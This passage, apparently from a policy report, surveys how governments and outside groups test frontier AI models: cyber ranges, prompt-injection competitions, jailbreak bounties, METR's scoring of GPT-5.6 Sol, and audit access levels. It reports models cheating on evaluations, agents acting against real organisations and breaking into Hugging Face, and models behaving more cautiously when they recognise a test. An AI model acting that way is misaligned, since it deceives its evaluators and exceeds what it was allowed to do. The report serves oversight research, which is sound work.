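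The test shows even less about well-defended companies. The range has no security staff watching for intruders and none of the defensive software that companies often use, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The range was also built to contain a route, which a real network may not have. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

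AISI has reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did, and can't just count how often it reached the goal.

### The harder network

To answer the objection about defences, AISI spent five months building a hardened network called Zero Energy with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Nobody planted an attack route in it. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

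On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two models had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level, so this result is much firmer than those from The Last Ones.

The models started without login details for the company's Windows domains. They had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division, which AISI had separated from the corporate and management networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in some headlines refers to the fastest run.

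At those prices, 12 runs cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. Building the network took five months of skilled work, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. A test that every new model passes can't show which is more dangerous, so the laboratory has to start building the next one. This recurring work is a strong argument for a steady budget and a permanent engineering team.

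Zero Energy still differed from a live network in several ways:

- It had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI team responding to the attack.
- AISI turned off one family of Windows protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The company had no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual today.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended.

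The router fault makes the result weaker evidence about how the models would get past a company's outer defences. It does less to weaken AISI's claim that the models did original research, devised new techniques and built their own tools. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

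A laboratory that runs such tests also needs secure facilities. In another of AISI's 2026 cyber tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### The fragile American centre

The US laboratory opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been used "under the guise of national security". The centre remained responsible for testing models and making voluntary agreements with developers, but put more emphasis on American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

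Its leadership then changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In the autumn the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

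Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year. In June, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the job would cost, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still decide its funding each year.

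By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The assessment of Kimi K3 seems to have been among the last. AISI, by contrast, kept publishing through the autumn and released an investigation of its own testing incident. In November the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The centre's staff may still be testing models and briefing officials, but unpublished work doesn't help the companies that use those models or the researchers who could find errors in the tests.

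#### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from The Information, a news site, that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes its AI decisions because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

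That reason is serious, because a laboratory can produce an excellent report that never reaches anyone with the power to act on it. Some supporters of the move also expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that political staff could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Readers might also suspect that findings had been made harsher for political reasons. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. If the centre had published a damning report on Anthropic that month, readers would have had trouble telling whether it reflected the test results or the dispute.

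A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish results by a set date would probably protect the centre better than its place in the government hierarchy. Physical distance from the White House would not be enough, since the president also appoints the commerce secretary.

#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gave part of the testing job to the security agencies. It set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

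The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

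There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Attackers could learn from a detailed public threshold which abilities the government fears most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it. Research centres with security clearance could check the NSA's work without publishing it. But many of them depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

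The administration has not published its August 2026 framework for testing frontier models either, so the public cannot see who decides, how long a developer must wait or whether a bad result has any consequence. Publishing these details would not help an attacker, though keeping particular test questions secret does protect the test.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

Governments will not test every AI model themselves. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on companies' internal checks and outside auditors. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials remain able to verify compliance. He said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government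 is "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. Aviation had a similar arrangement, which failed badly when officials no longer understood enough of what they were verifying.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. It could hardly employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under this system. By the time Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

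The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and allowed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent them documents that described it.

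Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A panel of international aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and limited what it could delegate on new safety-critical designs.

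An AI developer could make a comparable change without intending to deceive anyone. It might test a model as a chatbot, then give it access to a company's email and payment systems before release. The auditor's report would still be accurate about the chatbot. An official would need some technical knowledge to realise that the new tools required a new test, and a laboratory that never runs tests will struggle to keep staff with that knowledge. The scores alone showed 12 successes out of 12 in Zero Energy, but AISI could report the router fault because its staff had built the network and could study what the models did there.

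## How do outside red teams and evaluators work?

People outside government also test AI models. Some enter public competitions or report flaws to a company that pays a bounty for each one it accepts. Others belong to networks of experts whom a developer has selected. A few organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Irregular, have permanent staff who evaluate models. To judge any of their results, a reader needs to know who chose the testers, what they could attack, who scored the attempts, and whether anyone tested the model again after the flaws were fixed.

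### Open competitions and bounties

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make language models from eight developers misbehave. The organisers called it the largest public exercise of its kind in their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person. According to CyberScoop, the event showed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Eight short conversations are enough to find a weak safeguard, but they provide little evidence of how well a strong safeguard would withstand a patient attacker.

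The organisers of a later DEF CON challenge changed the task, as the winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. Participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model should be good at. This made the exercise closer to an audit, because a successful entry showed that the published description was wrong.

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a harder competition on indirect prompt injection, with help from several developers and the British and American government laboratories. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition worked.

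The competition was open to anyone, and 464 people entered for a share of $40,000. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, such as an assistant sorting a user's email. Each scenario set where the attacker could write and which harmful action they had to get the agent to take. The website hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants would not all attack the most famous one. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then scored whether the agent's reply had hidden it from the user. An attack had to pass both checks. The organisers set the judge's pass mark at above 7 out of 10, based on experience with earlier competitions, and did not tune it on the new data.

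Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. They succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to fool, and how the developer trained them seemed to matter more. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

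The model ranking is more trustworthy than the attack success rates. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, but a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. If 1,000 beginners had joined, the success rates would probably have fallen without any model becoming safer. Attackers could also see the whole conversation before writing anything, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

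After the competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the two government laboratories received everything. The public got the test software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight model but on none of the closed ones. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks. Of these, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

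A newer model may resist old attacks and still fall to new ones, so Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. Automated attackers may make this retesting cheaper. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that one such attacker did substantially better than the human participants on the 2025 scenarios, but cautions that it is not better than people at everything.

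Bounties run longer than competitions, and the company decides which reports count. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that could cause real harm but are not conventional security flaws. Its older security bounty had paid for 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Invited expert networks

An open contest is a poor way to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because the winning entries would be dangerous. Companies therefore select people for this work. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI vets applicants for its red-team network, commissions each engagement and chooses which members to use, some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Applicants accepted to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

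Experts are most useful for judging whether a model's advice would work in practice. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The specialists then scored how much the model would help novices and experts like themselves, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A virologist can spot a missing step that an automated test would overlook. But virologists have to guess what a beginner could do with the advice, and they may have forgotten what beginners find hard. A trial with novices would measure this directly but cost much more.

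The developer usually controls the scoring and the report. OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions to their bounties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons against criteria that participants can't see, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a company has less to explain if it rates one as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in better terms for testers, since both find jailbreaks themselves and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, but they quote the programmes' rules. Anthropic's rules forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Outsiders then can't check the fix, and the developer decides whether to call the experts back.

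### Specialist organisations

An organisation with permanent staff can build its own tests and reuse them on each new model. In its answers to a 2025 questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, OpenAI said that several outside groups had tested its o3 model. METR measured what the model could do without human help, Apollo Research looked for scheming (deception in pursuit of a hidden goal), and Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, tested attacks on computer networks. No evaluator had continuous access for more than about three weeks. Zhipu said it had arranged outside tests but declined to name the testers, and xAI said it had commissioned none.

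Companies also ask these organisations to review a method when repeating the experiment would cost too much. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed that work, but OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

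METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. For the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds, but it did not share them. METR could therefore help improve the experiment but could not check the decision based on it.

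Under OpenAI's contracts, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and testers need written approval to publish anything based on them. After release, anyone can repeat the tests on the public version and publish freely, but by then the testers have usually lost the special access that made the first tests informative.

### How scoring changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR also received answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software.

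METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks, measuring how long skilled people need for each one, and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated often, more than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

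| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure can make a model look too weak, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. It added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could have got a different result even with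 the same scoring rule.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its evidence was the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

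OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text. According to METR, both sides understood that this review was meant to protect confidential information, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The public can read only the reports that companies have approved, so it can't tell how often they have refused approval.

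### What a clean result means

If 300 attacks on a model all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is still about 1%. The same bound applies to a trial in which none of 300 novices succeeds. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n* because ln 0.05 is roughly −3. A 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts with no successes.

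Even this bound assumes that the trials are independent. A team might think of ten ideas and try 30 wordings of each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has run only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%.

Relying on test results also means assuming that the tests resemble later use, but attackers don't pick their requests at random. They see what fails, change it and try again. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers paid 127 people to attack a small model in this way, with bounties for success. Against a version with improved training, only 0.4% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers averaged about 52 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks.

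Attackers can also copy each other. If one attack in 10,000 works, a team that makes 300 random attempts has a 97% chance of missing it. Once someone posts a working attack online, other people can use it without searching. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A copied attack could therefore succeed 50% of the time or more, regardless of the rate suggested by earlier trials.

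Models may also behave differently in tests. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on the identity the user presented, even when the task was the same. They tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer visibly do. If a model is more careful with testers than with customers, even three million clean tests would only give a precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

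Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt doubts that reading a random sample of conversations would be enough, because it can't reveal a problem before it happens. Both are probably right, so an evaluator would want to read ordinary conversations and also test the model with deliberate attacks.

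GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed the incidents and told METR about them. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have made the model better at evading detection. According to METR, pre-release tests can't settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better unless evaluators have deep access to the company's internal systems, which embedded evaluators might get.

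### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Many researchers test released models without an invitation, which can break the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms prohibited common safety tests, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and allowed the companies to close accounts or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning.

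In the United States, a company could also try to sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues relied heavily on their own experience and informal talks with other researchers, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who were too worried to start. Their evidence shows that some researchers are afraid, but it doesn't measure how much research that fear has prevented.

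"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", a 2024 paper, proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal and restore any accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a role that Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave them at the time.

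Criminals could try to claim the protection by calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that it would depend on what a person had done, which a court could examine afterwards, and that universities could vet researchers and take responsibility for misuse. Examining conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits than for decisions about blocking accounts, because a court has months, whereas a company that sees a user asking about nerve agents has to decide quickly. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting beforehand is probably unavoidable. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, for instance over images that are illegal to produce.

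More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, though it left the scope somewhat unclear.

The US government has not gone as far. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't clearly cover research on problems such as biased or harmful answers. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety research from section 1201, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, although another federal agency, NTIA, had supported such research. The head of the office said the researchers'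 difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An advocacy group welcomed that reasoning in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because it implied that common testing techniques don't break this law. Companies can still close the accounts of researchers who use those techniques.

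In 2025 Longpre and other co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every affected company and track the repairs, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The Gray Swan results support sharing reports. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so a report to Anthropic alone would have left many users of other models exposed.

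Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of it.

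Some companies and researchers have since put parts of these proposals into practice. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, to support researchers whom a third party sues, and not to take legal action themselves. The safe harbour is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

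Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model after the US government intervened over the model's abilities. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. They can also warn other affected companies, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and it has no equivalent channel for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

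In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built an open-source tool for submitting reports on a shared form. The form has six required fields, and users can send the same report to several recipients. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working demonstration in July, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

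## How much access does an evaluator need to support a conclusion?

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can catch a chatbot giving a harmful answer, but to check whether the company followed its own rules, an evaluator has to read documents and talk to staff. Yet when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary customer.

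### From the public product to the company's files

Software testers have black-box access if they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can examine the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the signals inside it as it works), and with grey-box access they can examine part of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built and uses the model.

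| Access | What an evaluator can do with it | A claim the evaluator can then check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Send requests as a customer would | "The chatbot refuses to write ransomware." |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Switch off filters, or use a model trained to answer everything | "Without its filters, the model still can't write working ransomware." |
| Visible reasoning | Read what the model writes before it answers | "The model failed because the task was too hard, not because it held back." |
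| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | "A little retraining won't bring back the abilities we removed." |
| Model internals | Study activations and search for weaknesses mathematically | "The model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test." |
| Training records | Inspect data, code, logs and use of computing power | "The test questions weren't in the training data." |
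| Governance documents and staff interviews | Compare written rules with actual decisions | "The safety committee saw the results before it approved the release." |

A model may perform below its ability without refusing, even with its filters off. Its visible reasoning sometimes shows this, and an evaluator who can edit that reasoning can test how much this affects its results.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who had only queried o3 could have underestimated its rate of covert actions by almost half.

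Fine-tuning shows whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety measures. This matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights or let customers retrain the model, or when someone might steal it.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search for a failure instead of guessing. Some of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

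A model's internals can also reveal test awareness that it never writes down. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, it found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of it. The tools for reading activations are still imperfect, so finding no such signs would be useful evidence, but not proof, that a model was unaware of being tested.

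Training records cover what happened before the model was finished. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes that a third party review sensitive training material and report only the conclusion.

### Is querying ever enough?

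Casper and colleagues argue that querying the model is not enough, because good answers can't rule out failures on inputs the evaluator didn't try. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit. Such access produces concrete evidence about the system, doesn't depend on a theory of how the system works inside, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is harder to accept now that models can recognise tests. But an evaluator who studied only the internals would be guessing about behaviour, so a serious audit needs both kinds of access.

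Apollo Research and several of Casper's co-authors evaluate models for a living, so they stand to benefit from better access. Their case for it is still strong, because the developers' own testers use these methods. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get the same access as a company's internal evaluators unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

Evaluators need enough time as well as deep enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with access to a model's weights, an evaluator can do little in four days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box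 access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest jumps.

### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the developer as a whole. Their audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
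- information security, including theft of model weights or customer data
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues checked their proposed categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very serious harm. The proposal leaves out slower changes that no single company causes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. It does include a social category, which they say neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers.

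For each category, auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and the way it makes decisions. Looking at one part alone can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which the auditor is right about that part and wrong about the company. They describe four:

- Auditing the best-behaved system. The public chatbot passes, while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions.
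- Configuration drift. The company keeps the same model but lets it remember users' earlier conversations from a week after the audit.
- Safe parts in an unsafe whole. The model refuses to plan a break-in, but a user splits the job into ten innocent-looking questions and puts them to it in separate chats.
- A strong product beside weak internal security. The public service has good filters and usage limits, but a thief copies the weights from a poorly guarded server and runs the model without them.

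The third kind of error can also make a company look worse than it is, because strong controls may keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels state how much confidence an audit supports. At each higher level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
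| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
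| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; any relevant decision or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | Several million dollars a year |

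Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI" and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and in January 2026 they expected it to be achievable by mid-year.

They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a company could train a model it never mentions. Computing records could expose a hidden training run by revealing chips whose work nobody could account for, but keeping such records reliably is technically hard. Rewards for whistleblowers would help too. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and might one day allow the United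 States and China to check an agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose estimates and the levels themselves as preliminary sketches. INPO, the US nuclear industry's inspection body, spends about $5 million a year per member, which suggests that several million dollars is a reasonable figure for AAL-3. AAL-4 would probably cost more because its auditors, unlike INPO, would have to assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Nobody has yet audited the same company at two levels to see how much more the deeper audit finds.

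### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says: "We tested our new model's ability to break into company networks. It stayed below our danger threshold, so our safety committee approved the release."

An AAL-1 audit team gets three weeks. It runs its own attack tasks on several versions of the model with the filters off, reads the model's reasoning, and sees that the model gets stuck early each time. It also looks at the committee's written procedure and asks senior staff who reports to whom. The team can then honestly report that, in three weeks and with this access, it found no evidence that the model can break into a network by itself.

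That conclusion could be correct even if the developer's claim is false. The model might have performed much better with better tools. The company might have released a later version than the one it submitted. Or its own testers might have run five tests and shown the committee only the three with reassuring results. The auditor would miss this because it accepted the company's account of the meeting.

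An AAL-2 auditor spends months on the same claim. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, finds the two missing results in the logs, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model it examined. It reads the committee's records and interviews the engineers who ran the tests. It could then report that the committee approved the release on incomplete evidence, a fault that attacking the model would not have revealed.

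Even so, this auditor would miss forged records or a secret model. It could also miss violations through unlucky sampling. If the company made 40 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in two of them, an auditor who examined ten at random would have a 56% chance of missing both.

### The case against deep access

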